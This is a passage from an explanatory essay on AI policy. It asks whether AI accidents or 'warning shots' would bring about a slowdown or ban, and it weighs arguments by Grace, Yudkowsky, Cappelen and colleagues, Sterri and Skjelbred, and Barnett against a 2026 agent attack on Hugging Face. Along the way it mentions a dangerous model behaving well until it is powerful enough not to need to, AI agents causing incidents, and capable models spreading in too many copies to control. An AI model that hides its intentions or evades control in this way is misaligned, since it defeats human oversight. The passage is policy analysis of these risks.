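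So far Grace's account fits the record better. By the end of 2026, before AGI had arrived, the heads of frontier developers were publicly calling for a slowdown, and more than a thousand of their employees had signed a letter about it. Grace suggests that ordinary alarms can give people objective evidence to justify a caution they already felt. The OpenAI incident may have worked this way, since Amodei could point to an actual attack as well as his own judgment.

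Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end, but said that people would still disagree about them, as they do now. Alarm could also become respectable without having much effect. The law of continued failure predicts that OpenAI would handle its incidents clumsily, and the further incidents that agents caused during the summer are some evidence for that. But OpenAI had reportedly ignored its employees' warnings and then stopped some training within weeks of the attack. So institutions that fail badly can evidently improve a little, though perhaps not enough.

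### Would preventing small accidents make things worse?

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that one way for humanity to survive is to ban research into more powerful AI. They also argue that safety work could make a ban less likely if people restrict AI only after it hurts someone, because preventing small accidents leaves people complacent. They recommend being ready to use any accident that does happen to win support for a ban.

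An example with invented numbers shows when the effect would matter. Suppose a serious but survivable accident has a 40 percent chance of happening, and a 25 percent chance of leading to a ban that removes all further risk if it does. Without a ban, the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 27 percent. If safety work halves the chance of an accident and does nothing else, a ban becomes less likely and the overall risk rises to 28.5 percent.

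But safety work that prevents small accidents may also help prevent large ones. In this example, it only has to reduce the no-ban risk from 30 percent to 28.4 percent to make up for the lost warnings. If every accident led to a ban, it would have to reduce that risk to 22.5 percent. The argument therefore depends on how reliably disasters lead to restraint, and the sceptics' evidence about governments weakens it.

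Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred raise further objections in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They doubt that it is right to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed. They also think the accident would have to be the right size. AI companies could dismiss a small one as a fixable fault, while a huge one might come too late. There might also be no accident, because a dangerous model could behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to.

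Cappelen and colleagues reply that they want more effort put into turning an accident into effective policy, and that they never proposed causing accidents or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. This position is much easier to defend, but it gives nobody a reason to stop preventing accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that someone who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility in using it to demand a ban.

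Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about job losses than on a disaster, because job losses are harder to dismiss as a fault. They suggest that supporters of a ban might even favour faster automation, so that workers feel the shock all at once and organise. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a whole field. The Luddites failed to stop textile machines, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law inspired partly by worries about job losses. Angry workers in the United States would also have little influence on China, and faster automation would make the economy more dependent on AI, so AI would be harder to give up.

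By reporting near misses, companies can provide much of the value of small accidents without anyone getting hurt. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but other developers learned something about their own agents from it because OpenAI disclosed it. If a developer fixes such problems without disclosing them, it prevents the harm, but nobody else gets the warning.

### Could the disaster come too late?

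A disaster might convince governments to stop AI development after they have lost the ability to do so. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, works out how this could happen. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, starts from a particular plan. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that made the limit less effective, and let other countries check that they were complying. He then identifies 15 ways in which the plan could become harder or impossible, in four groups:

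- Governments lose track of the chips, for example because smugglers or military programmes hide too many.
- Developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, or on many small groups of chips in different places.
- Someone trains a dangerous model, and other people copy it.
- Politics gets in the way, because society depends on AI, companies lobby against limits, or countries refuse inspections.

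Of the 15, Barnett considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The reversible ones include company influence and the refusal of inspections, which a disaster might well change. The nearly irreversible ones are technical. Once a more efficient training method is public, nobody can make it secret again. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and no government could verify that a developer had deleted every copy.

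A five-year delay like the one after COVID-19 could make dangerous AI training much harder to detect. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train, about 24,000 chips could train it in four months, with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, about 100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after five years. Inspectors can find a data centre with 24,000 chips fairly easily, but they could miss a room with 100.

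A weak AI system might do too little damage to change anyone's mind about slowing development, but by the time a system can kill thousands, it might exist in too many copies to control. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments might pass one without noticing. He recommends measures that would make it possible to slow development later without slowing it now, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places, and improving the technology for monitoring them.

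Barnett's plan requires high certainty that nobody is cheating. Governments willing to accept less certainty could still slow the largest companies even after small groups had become impossible to monitor. That might be worth doing, because those companies would still have most of the money and talent, but it would protect less against a determined violator.

Even a timely disaster might not slow development, because in Tan's model a warning shot doesn't change the race if it only makes rivals fear a worse disaster.

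### What each side would have predicted for autumn 2026

The main arguments were all made before the July attack, so the attack can be used to test them roughly. Because none of them was about an incident this small, the predictions here are inferred from the arguments.

| Argument | What it implies for autumn 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soares: governments waste warning shots | A weak or misdirected government response | A voluntary accord and no federal law |
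| *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*: people punish a culprit | Anger at OpenAI, but strict rules only if the harm is great | Criticism of OpenAI, which released Astra in September |
| Yudkowsky: no signal makes alarm acceptable | Continued disagreement, with most insiders reluctant to sound alarmed | Continued disagreement, but many insiders called for slowing down |
| Grace: concern grows step by step | More people speak up, without a sudden consensus | More employees and executives did |
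| Kingdon: a window needs a ready proposal | A burst of activity that fades if nobody agrees on a bill | Several competing bills, none of which passed |

Soares would have expected Washington's inaction, but it is little evidence against his opponents, who were thinking of a disaster that killed a great many people. Yudkowsky's prediction about embarrassment was the least accurate. Kingdon's was fairly accurate, although the policy window may still be open because a new Congress meets in January 2027.
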